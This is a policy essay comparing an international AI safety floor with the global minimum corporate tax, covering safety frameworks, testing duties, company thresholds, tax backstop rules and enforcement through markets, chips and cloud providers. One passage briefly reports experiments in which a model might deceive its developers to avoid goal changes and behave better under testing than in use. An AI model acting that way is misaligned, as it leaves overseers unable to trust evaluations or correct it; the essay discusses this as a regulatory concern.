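A safety framework is the obvious candidate for a common requirement, because all nine of the laws, bills and voluntary schemes that CSIS compared call for developers to have one. But the level of risk considered acceptable still differs, because each company largely decides it for itself.

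Ayobami (2025) writes in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a self-published policy paper, that Meta's framework called for safeguards only when a model had every capability needed for a particular threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had some of them. One company could then hold back a model that another would release. A law that only requires developers to follow their own frameworks is like a tax law that lets each company choose its own rate.

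Required tests would be more demanding. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A common duty to test would have imposed a new obligation on the other four.

But a developer can follow a testing procedure without lowering the risk. If the law only requires a test, a company can get an alarming result, release the model anyway, and still comply. Public evaluators often cannot stop the release. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their own findings.

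Exceptions can weaken the duty further. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer cannot find suitable experts. Like the simplified test in the minimum tax, the first exception is meant to avoid detailed work where the answer seems clear. But deciding whether two models are similar enough takes judgement, unlike calculating whether a tax rate reaches 15%, and the developer has an interest in finding them similar.

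Test results come closest to measuring what a safety floor is meant to achieve, but they go out of date quickly. A test reflects the tasks and tools its designers had in mind, so one built for a chatbot may miss what the same model can do once it can run software and work for hours on its own. A pass on an old safety test can therefore be falsely reassuring, whereas a 15% tax rate means much the same in 2026 as it did in 2021.

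Test results also depend on the conditions of the test. Models like o1 do better with more time, so a developer could get a low score for dangerous capabilities by allowing little time. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even if each looks harmless when tested alone.

Rules that apply only once a model shows a dangerous property also give developers a reason not to look for it. Early experiments suggest that a model might deceive its developers to avoid having its goals changed, although researchers dispute how well these results predict behaviour outside the laboratory. If a model behaves better in a test than in use, even an honest developer can report a misleading result.

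Common tests could still make developers' results easier to compare, though they would not produce a single safety rate. Ayobami suggests learning from American bank regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the economic scenarios they used to check whether they could survive a downturn. Under a 2010 law, the central bank began supplying common scenarios, while banks could still use their own models to estimate losses. An AI regulator could similarly specify which dangerous tasks to test and the time and tools allowed, and leave developers to run the tests.

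### Why a safety percentage would mislead

Suppose a regulator defined a safety rate anyway, as the percentage of dangerous requests that a model refuses, and set the minimum at 99%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, which may be all they need.

A group that pays 14% tax instead of 15% leaves one-fifteenth of the minimum unpaid. There is no similar way to work out the harm from a model that refuses 98% of dangerous requests instead of 99%, because the harm depends on who is asking, how often they try and what they can do with the answer.

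Averaging makes the problem worse. Under the minimum tax, high tax on one company can offset low tax on another in the same country, because a euro of tax is worth the same whichever company pays it. But strong protection against cyberattacks doesn't prevent a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and nine well-guarded models don't make up for a tenth that anyone can misuse.

A safety floor would therefore need a separate minimum for each serious risk, and a developer would have to meet all of them for every model. Governments would have to agree on the list of risks and on how strict each minimum should be. The three dangers on every American list are a plausible starting point, since European rules cover similar ones. Large-scale manipulation, which only the European rules cover, would be harder to include.

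### Covering companies instead of models

A common safety requirement has no single rate, as a minimum tax does, but it still has to specify who must meet it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for "entity-based regulation", in which the law covers large AI companies rather than individual models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

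One argument for a threshold based on company spending is that the leading companies change more slowly than their models do, so legislators would not have to revise it as often as a threshold based on models. A high threshold would also exempt small companies and let regulators concentrate on a few large ones.

A company can also create dangers that do not come from any single model. It might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might combine a powerful model with a weaker one that contains dangerous biological data. Rules that cover only models above a compute threshold could miss all of these dangers.

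The approach also avoids the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. Developers continually retrain and combine models. A company could report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in all its systems, and report major decisions in between, instead of reporting on each "new" model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose everyday conduct can make a safe product risky. They contrast this with medicines, which regulators approve one at a time and which rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory.

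One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. The minimum tax is a precedent for this, since it counts the revenue of the whole group. However, a rule based on control would not cover a laboratory that a large developer funds but does not control.

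Spending would also be harder to measure than revenue because company accounts do not normally separate advanced AI research from other work. Countries would need common rules for deciding which spending counts. A fixed dollar threshold would cover fewer developers in countries where engineers and electricity are cheaper. An international threshold might have to combine spending with compute, despite the problems of counting compute.

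The most serious objection is that smaller developers could also produce dangerous models. Governor Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, shows why size can be misleading. CSIS gives its reported cost as only $6 million, although the full cost of developing it seems to have been much higher.

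Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and admit that they have no very good answer. The tax threshold is a poor guide in that case. A group just below the €750 million threshold can avoid only the tax on its own profits, but a small developer could release a model that causes as much harm as one from a company a hundred times its size.

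For that reason, regulators probably also need the power to designate dangerous models below the threshold, as the European AI Office can. This requires some of the judgement that a threshold is supposed to avoid, and countries may disagree about particular models. But it seems better than ignoring a known danger because the developer is small.

### What a safety floor can borrow

The minimum tax offers a workable way to decide who a safety requirement covers. Countries can agree on a size threshold, apply it to the whole corporate group and use several years of data so that companies do not keep moving in and out of coverage. They should not copy the tax's exemptions for governments and non-profit organisations. Those exemptions make sense for bodies that usually pay no corporate tax, but a state laboratory or a charity could also train a dangerous model.

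The tax also leaves countries free to do more than the minimum. In the 2020 blueprint, the OECD said each country could still decide whether to have a corporate tax and at what rate. The EU went further than the model rules by also covering large groups that operate in only one country. An AI agreement could give governments the same freedom, so the EU could join without dropping its rules on manipulation, even if the agreement left them out.

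Strictness is harder to define for safety rules than for tax rates. A country with a 25% effective tax rate has met a 15% minimum. A country that requires yearly audits but no incident reporting is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. If the floor required both, the audits could not make up for the missing reports. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would satisfy a floor that required reports within 15 days, but it would not help meet a minimum for testing.

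Another risk is that the minimum becomes the norm. Koch and colleagues write that countries with tax rates moderately above 15% may come under pressure to cut them towards the floor. An AI company could likewise argue that a country has no reason to demand more than the international minimum. A weak floor could then make stricter national rules harder to defend, even if the agreement expressly allowed them.

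## How other countries collect the tax a low-tax country leaves uncollected

The group in the last example owes a top-up tax of €9.7 million on its profit in a low-tax country. The rules set a fixed order in which countries may collect it, and a country's claim depends on what the countries ahead of it have done.

### Three claims on €9.7 million

The low-tax country has the first right to collect the tax. If it has a domestic top-up tax, the subsidiary pays the €9.7 million to the local tax authority. Other countries subtract that payment from what they would have charged, which leaves them nothing to collect. They subtract it only if they accept that the domestic tax follows the common rules, which is what "qualified" means in the tax's official name.

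The October 2021 agreement described the parent-country rule and the backstop. The domestic top-up tax, which gives the low-tax country first claim, was added in the model rules two months later. This greatly affected who gets the money, because most large multinationals have their parent company in a rich country, which would otherwise collect the tax.

If the low-tax country has no such tax, the parent company pays the €9.7 million to its own government under the parent-country rule. If it owned only 80% of the subsidiary, it would pay 80% of the top-up, or €7.76 million. If the parent's country does not apply the rule, the right to collect passes down the chain of ownership. For example, if the parent holds the subsidiary through a company in the Netherlands, the Netherlands can collect.

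The backstop applies when neither of these rules does. Every country that has the backstop and hosts part of the group takes a share, which the EU directive calculates as follows:

country's share = ½ × (group's employees there ÷ group's employees in all backstop countries) + ½ × (group's tangible assets there ÷ group's tangible assets in all backstop countries)

Suppose the group has 4,000 employees and €400 million of tangible assets in countries that apply the backstop. One of these countries has 3,000 of the employees (75%) and €100 million of the assets (25%). The average of the two shares is 50%, so that country collects half the tax, €4.85 million, and the others divide the rest.

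Employees and assets in countries without the backstop do not count when shares are calculated. If the other countries in the example repealed theirs, the first country's share would rise to 100% and it would collect the full €9.7 million. Repealing the backstop in one country therefore does not lower the group's tax bill as long as another country where the group has staff or assets keeps it.

A government collects its share from the group's local companies, either by charging them an extra tax or by refusing to let them deduct some of their costs. At a corporate tax rate of 25%, it would have to refuse €19.4 million of deductions to raise €4.85 million. If the local companies have too few deductions in one year, the government carries the remainder forward. It generally gets no share of new top-ups until it has collected the earlier share.

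Koch and colleagues point out that the backstop may push a group to move activity out of a country that applies it. But under the formula, moving half the staff only changes which governments collect the tax. To avoid the tax, the group would have to leave every country that applies the backstop, and that would cost most large companies far more than the tax.

### Why refusing gives the money away

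Before the minimum tax, a low-tax country could offer this group a tax bill of €5 million on a profit of €100 million. It can no longer do so once other countries apply the rules. The table shows the result in millions of euros.

| | Low-tax country collects | Other countries collect | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-tax country has a domestic top-up tax | 14.7 | 0 | 14.7 |
| It has none, but another country collects | 5 | 9.7 | 14.7 |
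| It has none, and no other country collects | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the first two rows the group pays the same, so it has no tax reason to prefer a country that refuses. The low-tax country can only decide whether the €9.7 million goes to its own treasury or to another country's.

The low-tax country could also raise its general corporate tax rate to 15%, but Koch and colleagues explain why a domestic top-up tax is usually more attractive. A higher general rate would raise taxes for every local business, including smaller companies, and would also apply to profit that the substance exclusion protects. It would bring in €15 million from the group in the example instead of €14.7 million. With a top-up tax, the country can keep offering its low rate to other businesses.

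The parent's country might likewise leave out the parent-country rule so that its multinationals can go on using tax havens. If the haven has no domestic top-up tax either, countries with the backstop collect the money, and the parent's country gives up revenue without helping its companies.

Tsilly Dagan, a professor of tax law at Oxford, calls the arrangement a "defensive device" against defection. In *GLoBE*, a 2023 article on the costs of tax cooperation, she does not treat wide participation as proof that the deal benefits everyone who joins. A country may join because staying out has become worse, even if it would have preferred no agreement. The small country in the earlier tax-cutting game, for example, loses some revenue under a floor, but once the others enforce one, it gains by adopting the tax.

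Dagan worries most about developing countries, which had little control over the agenda and lose some of their ability to attract investment with low taxes. She also warns that the mechanism that keeps countries in the agreement may lock them in even if its leaders later change the terms to suit themselves, or if someone proposes a better system. This objection is fair and would apply at least as strongly to an AI agreement drafted by the few countries that host frontier developers.

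The incentive would be harder to copy for AI safety. A country that refuses the minimum tax can see how much money it has handed to other governments, but refusing to require safety tests gives them no revenue. A minimum AI safety standard would therefore need some other way to put countries that refuse it at a disadvantage.

### When staying out still pays

Everything so far depends on another country collecting the tax. The legal scholar Wei Cui examined this condition in his 2024 article *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*. As Koch and colleagues report his analysis, a low-tax country may do best without a domestic top-up tax if no other country applies the parent-country rule or the backstop to its multinationals. In this case, shown in the third row of the table, the group pays only €5 million and has as strong a reason to report profit in the low-tax country as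 it did before 2021.

Most low-tax countries host some groups that other countries would charge the top-up tax and some that they would not. Suppose one such country hosts ten groups like the one in the example. If it adopts its own top-up tax, the groups that other countries would charge stay, since they would pay 15% anyway. Assume that the rest move their profit to a haven that has not adopted the tax.

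Without a top-up tax, the country collects €5 million from each of the ten groups, or €50 million in all. With the tax, it collects €14.7 million from each group that stays. If other countries' rules reach seven of the groups and only those seven stay, the country collects €102.9 million, about twice as much as without the tax. If the rules reach only three, it collects €44.1 million, which is less than it would collect without the tax. The country breaks even when the rules reach about 34% of the groups.

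Real companies would not all leave so readily, which lowers the break-even point. A country with no corporate tax loses no tax revenue when a group leaves, so it gains tax revenue by adopting the minimum tax even if the rules reach only one group. But it may lose some registration fees and some jobs for lawyers and accountants.

A haven's choice therefore depends heavily on what other countries have already done. Most havens have a reason to tax only when many countries apply the parent-country rule or the backstop. Koch and colleagues add that a haven may gain from keeping its taxes low as its competitors raise theirs, because it attracts the groups that can still benefit from a low rate.

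The side-by-side exemption for American groups gives some havens a reason not to adopt a top-up tax, because other countries can no longer collect the tax that those havens don't charge these groups. In the example, a country where eight of the ten groups have an American parent would now collect more without a top-up tax, provided those eight would leave if it imposed one.

### Do countries respond to one another?

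If the argument is right, domestic top-up taxes should be more common in countries whose foreign investors come from places with the parent-country rule. Koch and colleagues tested this with data on 104 countries and territories.

For each country, the researchers identified the ten countries that had invested most there and calculated the shares of those ten that had the parent-country rule and the backstop. They then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, to estimate how these shares were related to whether the country had adopted a domestic top-up tax by 2026. They also took account of the country's corporate tax rate in 2021, whether it was a tax haven, the size of its economy, its labour force, and its inward and outward investment.

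A country was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax when the share of its main investors with the parent-country rule was 10 points higher (one more investor out of ten). The estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level but imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 15 points.

Low-tax countries were also more likely to adopt the tax, as the theory predicts. In a larger sample of 209 countries and territories, a corporate tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with a probability of adoption 1.2 percentage points higher.

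The regression showed no similar effect for the backstop. The estimate was slightly negative and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This may have little to do with whether the backstop works. Countries began applying it only in 2025, a year after the first parent-country rules. Most countries that have it also have the parent-country rule, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The backstop is also partly meant to put pressure on parent countries that leave out the parent-country rule, and this regression did not measure that pressure.

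Koch and colleagues conclude that countries act strategically, but their test compares countries at one point in time, so it cannot show that investor countries' laws came first and caused the others. EU membership could also explain part of the association, and the regression did not separately control for it. EU countries invest heavily in one another, and an EU directive required nearly all of them to adopt the parent-country rule and the backstop. Many also adopted the domestic tax. A study that followed countries year by year and examined those outside the EU separately would be more convincing.

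### What low-tax countries are earning

Low-tax countries that adopted the 15% rate are now receiving large sums, often more than they had forecast.

Ireland, with a standard corporate tax rate of 12.5%, is the largest of the four countries considered here. In *More Revenue and More Concentration*, a paper from Ireland's fiscal watchdog, Cronin (2025) estimated that the top-up would have raised corporate tax revenue by an average of 18% between 2018 and 2022. An 18% increase on the €28.1 billion Ireland collected in 2024 would be about €5 billion a year. Cronin assumed that companies and other countries would not change their behaviour.

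Multinationals paid Ireland an extra €1 billion in July 2026 as the 15% rate took effect, according to The Irish Times' *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July* (2026). In December the finance minister, Simon Harris, forecast €5 billion for 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The government's 2027 forecast is about what Cronin expected, but it does not expect revenue to stay that high.

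Ireland collected a record €10.8 billion of corporate tax in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). The top-up tax is only part of that total, which also includes ordinary tax on strong profits in the technology sector.

Guernsey, a British Crown dependency where most companies pay no corporate tax, expects £88 million from the minimum tax for the 2025 tax year, £84 million for 2026 and £79 million for 2027. The total of about £250 million is more than double the earlier estimate of £120 million, according to Guernsey Press' *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (2026). The windfall allowed the island's senior political committee to propose delaying a new sales tax by a year, to 2029. Its treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, warned that receipts would probably fall after two or three years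 and should not fund everyday spending.

Neighbouring Jersey estimated in August 2024 that its tax would raise £52 million a year, according to ITV's *New tax on Jersey's largest companies could raise £67m* (2024). Because this forecast was made before the tax began, it is weaker evidence than the Irish receipts or Guernsey's revised estimates. Jersey's official forecasters had trouble predicting the revenue for the reason Cui's analysis would suggest. They wrote in the Income Forecasting Group's *Summer 2025 Forecast* (2025) that it depended on how other countries applied the rules and on how companies responded.

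Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025, when it introduced one at 15% for large multinationals. Koch and colleagues count it among the places with no minimum tax rules, because this is an ordinary income tax and not a domestic top-up tax in the official sense. But the tax has much the same effect, since it raises a multinational's effective rate in Bermuda and leaves other countries less to collect.

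Bermuda's receipts from the tax are very large for an island of about 64,000 people. The government projected $753.2 million for the 2026–27 budget year, roughly a third of all its revenue. The previous year, it transferred $279 million from the tax to its general budget, up from a first estimate of $187.5 million, and set aside another $605 million to repay a bond, according to The Royal Gazette, a local newspaper. By September 2026 the tax agency had collected more than $1 billion in total, according to *Burt* (Solomon, 2026), an article on the premier's statement to parliament.

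In November the government forecast a bigger budget surplus and announced payroll tax cuts for January (The Royal Gazette's *Payroll taxes to be cut as bigger budget surplus is forecast* (2026)). Earlier in the year, though, it had warned that corporate tax revenue might peak in 2025.

Parkinson told the *Financial Times* in October 2026 that fewer than 10% of multinationals were moving out of Guernsey because of the tax, according to *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026), a law professor's collection of commentary. Parkinson has an obvious interest in saying that few companies are leaving, but the revised revenue estimates support his claim for now.

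In Bermuda, the number of exempted companies, which are locally registered but do business mainly abroad, fell below 10,000 in late 2025 for the first time in at least six years. Kent (2026) linked the fall to the new tax in *Exempt company numbers drop as tax kicks in*. But the number of companies is a poor measure of how much profit has left Bermuda, since a group can close several empty subsidiaries and keep all its profit on the island.

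These receipts support the central prediction about incentives, since places that built their economies on low corporate taxes are collecting the 15% themselves instead of leaving it to other countries. They are weaker evidence on whether profit shifting has fallen. A haven can collect a large top-up tax only if companies still report a lot of profit there, and the countries where the customers live may get none of that tax. Speck quotes the tax commentator Andrew Leahey, who argues that the better test is whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profit.

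### Can a country tax profit it has no link to?

The backstop is legally the most contested of the three rules. In the example, the group's local company in the country that collected €4.85 million has already paid full tax on its own profit. It owns no part of the low-taxed subsidiary and may never have done business with it. The government taxes the local company anyway, because another company in the group paid too little tax in a third country.

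Critics say the backstop breaks with a century of practice. A country normally taxes its resident people and companies, or income earned there. The parent-country rule fits this tradition well enough, since a government taxes its own resident company on the profit of businesses that company owns. Many countries had similar rules for foreign subsidiaries long before 2021. The backstop lets a country tax profit that it has no link to through residence, ownership or source.

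The critics also argue that charging the low-taxed subsidiary's sister company is a way around tax treaties. Under the standard treaty, a country may tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory. The low-taxed subsidiary has none in the country applying the backstop.

Defenders reply that the taxpayer is the local company, which the country is entitled to tax. Treaties mostly leave governments free to decide how to tax their own residents, and the foreign profit is used only to calculate the tax due. Defenders also argue that a multinational is one business under common control. Its parts share a brand, technology and management, so treating the profit in a tax haven as unconnected with the staff and factories elsewhere is artificial.

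The first reply is too broad, because it would also let a government charge a local bakery for the profits of an unrelated foreign bank, as long as it sent the bill to the bakery. The second is stronger, because common control gives the government a reason to charge one company for another's profits. But the sharing formula weakens this reply, because it divides the bill among the countries that apply the backstop without limiting it to what their staff and assets could plausibly have contributed. If only one country applied the rule, it could collect the entire €9.7 million even if it had 50 of the group's 50,000 employees.

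Defenders can also point to the October 2021 agreement, in which every participating country accepted that others might apply the rules to companies in its territory. This is a good political argument against a government that signed, but a weaker legal one, because the agreement is not a treaty and companies never consented to it. The political argument has also weakened since the United States withdrew its support and threatened to retaliate against countries that charged American firms.

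In 2024 the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to strike down Belgium's backstop. It argued, among other things, that the rule violated companies' property rights and freedom to do business, and treated similar companies unequally. Belgium had adopted the backstop to comply with the EU directive, which a national court cannot declare invalid. In July 2025 the Belgian court therefore referred the question of the directive's validity to the EU Court of Justice.

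The case concerns the directive's own articles on the backstop. If the Court of Justice declared them invalid, the backstop would lose its legal basis across the EU, not just in Belgium. Most of the countries that apply it are EU members. The domestic top-up tax and the parent-country rule would remain. But a group with thousands of employees in the EU could still keep the €9.7 million if its parent were in a country without the parent-country rule and its low-taxed profit were in a haven without a top-up tax.

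## Enforcing AI safety rules from abroad: market access, chips and cloud computing

If a low-tax country leaves €9.7 million of top-up tax uncollected, another country can collect it a year later, and the multinational group loses what it gained from the low rate.

A foreign government cannot make up for a skipped safety test by charging the developer. If a developer releases a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the government might charge it what the test would have cost, but people would still be using an untested model. Delay also matters more for safety tests than for taxes. A tax debt keeps its value while a government waits for the company's accounts, but a test is most useful before release, when a bad result can still stop the model from being released.

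Another country could run the missing safety test itself, but only with access to the model. To apply the tax backstop, an authority needs the group's figures and a local company to charge, while a safety tester needs to question the model at length, often with some safeguards switched off. The tester may also need the model weights, which the developer guards closely and usually keeps on computers abroad.

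A foreign government therefore has to control something that the developer or the host country wants, such as customers, chips or computing power, and withhold it until someone runs the test.

### Keeping untested models off the market

A market-access condition lets a company sell a product in a country only if the product meets that country's requirements, wherever it was made. Carmakers have long worked under such conditions. The EU's AI Act applies them to general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its availability in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

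The AI Office can also obtain access to a model and run its own evaluations, according to Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). This power is the closest equivalent in AI to the minimum tax's backstop. A foreign regulator can run a test that the host country never required, because a developer that refuses access may lose its European customers.

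The AI Office has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "in extreme cases" even recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

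Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools. But he told Soares that a developer can reply that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. The regulator might then have to start again with the new model. Pandit suggests that regulators could instead require precautions, such as limits on internet access, until the developer has dealt with the problem.

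### How large a market is large enough?

Whether the threat works depends on how much of the developer's profit comes from the countries making it. Suppose a developer earns €500 million a year from its models, and a coalition's safety rules would cost it €130 million a year in tests and delayed releases. If it refuses to comply, it loses all its customers in the coalition. It has a financial reason to comply when:

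coalition's share of profit × total profit > cost of complying

| Coalition's share of profit | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €150m | €130m | Comply |
| 20% | €100m | €130m | Give up the coalition's market |

The two costs are equal at 26%. The minimum tax's backstop has no such threshold, because a country with only a few of a multinational group's employees can sometimes collect the entire top-up tax.

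In practice, the coalition would probably need a larger share. If a 30% coalition catches only three violations in four, the developer's expected loss from skipping the tests is €112.5 million, and skipping them is still the better choice. The break-even share rises to about 35%. Customers can also reduce the expected loss by buying the model through a foreign subsidiary or hiding their location online. If a third of the coalition's business continues this way, the expected loss under a 30% coalition falls from €150 million to €100 million, even if the coalition catches every violation.

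Fines add only limited pressure to comply. If the developer's revenue is €2 billion, a 3% fine comes to €60 million. A developer that faced one such fine a year and no other penalty would pay it rather than comply, because compliance costs more than twice as much. Larger fines work only up to the amount the developer earns in the coalition, because it can leave if a fine exceeds that.

Whether a developer complies also depends on what the coalition demands. Suppose the tests cost €30 million, and the other €100 million is profit lost by delaying releases worldwide. If the coalition only forbids sales in its own territory until the tests are finished, the developer can sell everywhere else in the meantime. If the coalition accounts for 10% of the developer's profit, the delay then costs the developer €10 million. Even this small coalition can get the tests done, because compliance costs €40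 million in total and exclusion costs €50 million.

But for several months, customers elsewhere would be using an untested model, and one of them could use it to attack a hospital or a power grid inside the coalition. To prevent that, the coalition has to require the developer to run the tests before releasing the model anywhere. For this demand to work, the coalition's market must account for more than 26% of the developer's profit, and the coalition must be willing to carry out its threat to block access to that market, even though its own businesses would lose the model.

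### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. Participating countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

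The proposal partly solves the problem of access to the model. The host country's regulator supervises the tests, so no foreign inspector has to see how the model works. Trager and colleagues expect this to reassure governments worried that inspectors would leak their developers' secrets. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the new organisation to monitor companies for them.

Certification would also give careful developers a reason to want stricter enforcement. If a country with four careful developers and one careless one lost its certificate, all five would lose foreign sales. The careful ones would then press their government to act against the fifth. But a coalition might hesitate to punish four companies that had done nothing wrong.

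Enforcing an international agreement is usually expensive and damages goodwill, so each country hopes that another will do it. The minimum tax avoids this problem by letting the country that enforces it keep the revenue. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement compulsory instead. To be certified, a country would have to write restrictions on trade with uncertified countries into its law, and it would risk losing its certificate if it kept trading freely with them. They accept that this would be harder to launch, and that if one important country left, others might follow.

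The precedents are encouraging but hard to interpret. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Governments evidently respond to such lists, but the paper concedes that the effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

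The ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be the hardest part to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell from a car which AI model helped design its brakes. A rule that covered only the sale of models and AI services would be more practical. But if the United States or China fell below the standard, the coalition would still have to refuse it a certificate and lose access to some of the world's best models.

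### Making the parent company responsible

Under the minimum tax, a parent company's home country may collect tax on a foreign subsidiary's profit. A government could similarly require developers based in its country to follow its safety rules wherever they train models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) discusses oversight of models that a company trains at home or abroad, and of large foreign computing jobs in American-owned data centres.

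American law already covers data that American companies store in other countries. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after American authorities had trouble obtaining such data (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). An American safety law with similar reach would still apply to an American developer that moved its training to Argentina. To avoid the law, the developer would have to move its headquarters as well.

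The rule fails when the parent company's own country is the source of the problem. Tax havens usually host subsidiaries of companies based elsewhere, so the parent's government can step in. Most frontier AI developers have their headquarters and main operations in the same country, either the United States or China, so a duty on parent companies adds nothing if that country's government doesn't want to require a test.

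Ownership is also a poorer basis for assigning responsibility for AI safety than for tax. A parent that owns 80% of a subsidiary pays 80% of its top-up tax, but safety tests can't be divided in proportion to ownership. A company with a 20% stake in an AI laboratory may have no power to order a test. The country where a subsidiary operates may also forbid it to send test results abroad.

### Chips in exchange for safety rules

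Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the sensitive goods on nuclear export lists have six to 59 manufacturers each. He proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Heim and colleagues discuss a similar club whose members would get chips in return for supervising companies that rent out computing power.

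Unlike a sales ban, withholding chips takes effect before a model is trained. A developer without chips cannot train a dangerous model for sale, for its own use or for an army. But an exporter can refuse only future shipments, and chips that a country has already received keep working. The pressure on that country therefore builds slowly, as its chips age and its rivals get newer ones.

Smugglers weaken the measure further. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, too few to train a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations within a few months, but enough to run existing models or train smaller ones.

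Developers can also learn to train capable models with less computing power. Gomes points out that DeepSeek built its R1 model under American export restrictions. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for huge data centres. Heim and colleagues add that a chip club might damage the American chip industry, and that the club depends on the United States and its partners keeping their technical lead.

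The measure would put the most pressure on countries that want to become hosts and have to import their chips. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. Taiwanese factories make many of those chips with Dutch machines, so other countries have some power over supply, but using it against the United States would be an extraordinary step.

### What a cloud company can see

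Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Heim and colleagues propose giving these companies a role like that of banks, which check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. A cloud company would identify any customer using enough chips to train a frontier model, keep records of the work, and report it to a regulator. If the developer broke the rules, the regulator could order the cloud company to cut off the developer's access.

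The cloud company already has some of the information it would need. Its billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can roughly estimate the total amount of computation. Patterns of power use and of traffic between chips can help show whether the customer is training a new model or running an existing one.

Without access to a developer's code and data, a cloud company cannot confirm that the developer ran a particular safety test. Special hardware may eventually let developers prove this without revealing either. For now, cloud companies are much better placed to help enforce a duty to register large training runs than a duty to test the resulting models.

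A developer could also divide a training run among three cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring how fast a customer computes as well as how much, and letting cloud companies share information. They worry more about cloud companies that don't want to catch the developer. Google trains models in its own data centres, while Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. Both partners profit from fast progress, so they have a strong incentive to agree on false reports. Outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers would help, but they require a government that is willing to investigate.

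Few governments could use this measure against a foreign developer. Research cited by Gomes found that 30 countries hosted public cloud sites with AI chips. But the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters and China had about 15%, which left roughly a tenth for all other countries.

Heim and colleagues warn that cloud customers may move to countries with lighter supervision, and that some governments may encourage this. They compare it with Ireland's use of low corporate tax to attract multinationals. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

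### A levy on untested models

A levy would copy the top-up tax most closely. In the earlier example, the developer saves €130 million by skipping the tests, so a foreign government could charge it €130 million.

| Developer's choice | Levy | Profit left | Model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | None | €370m | Yes |
| Skips the tests | None | €500m | No |
| Skips the tests | €130m | €370m | No |
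| Skips the tests | €140m | €360m | No |

A levy of €130 million removes the developer's gain from skipping the tests, so its careful competitors are no longer at a disadvantage. The levy has succeeded by the standard of the minimum tax, but the model is still untested and the developer has no financial reason to test it.

If the levy is €140 million, testing is cheaper than paying it. But a levy that high, like a sales ban, works only if the coalition's market is large enough. A coalition that accounts for 30% of the developer's profit can charge €140 million, because leaving would cost the developer €150 million. If the coalition accounted for only 20%, the developer would lose €100 million by leaving, which is less than the levy. A developer racing a rival might also pay the levy instead of testing, to release its model a month earlier.

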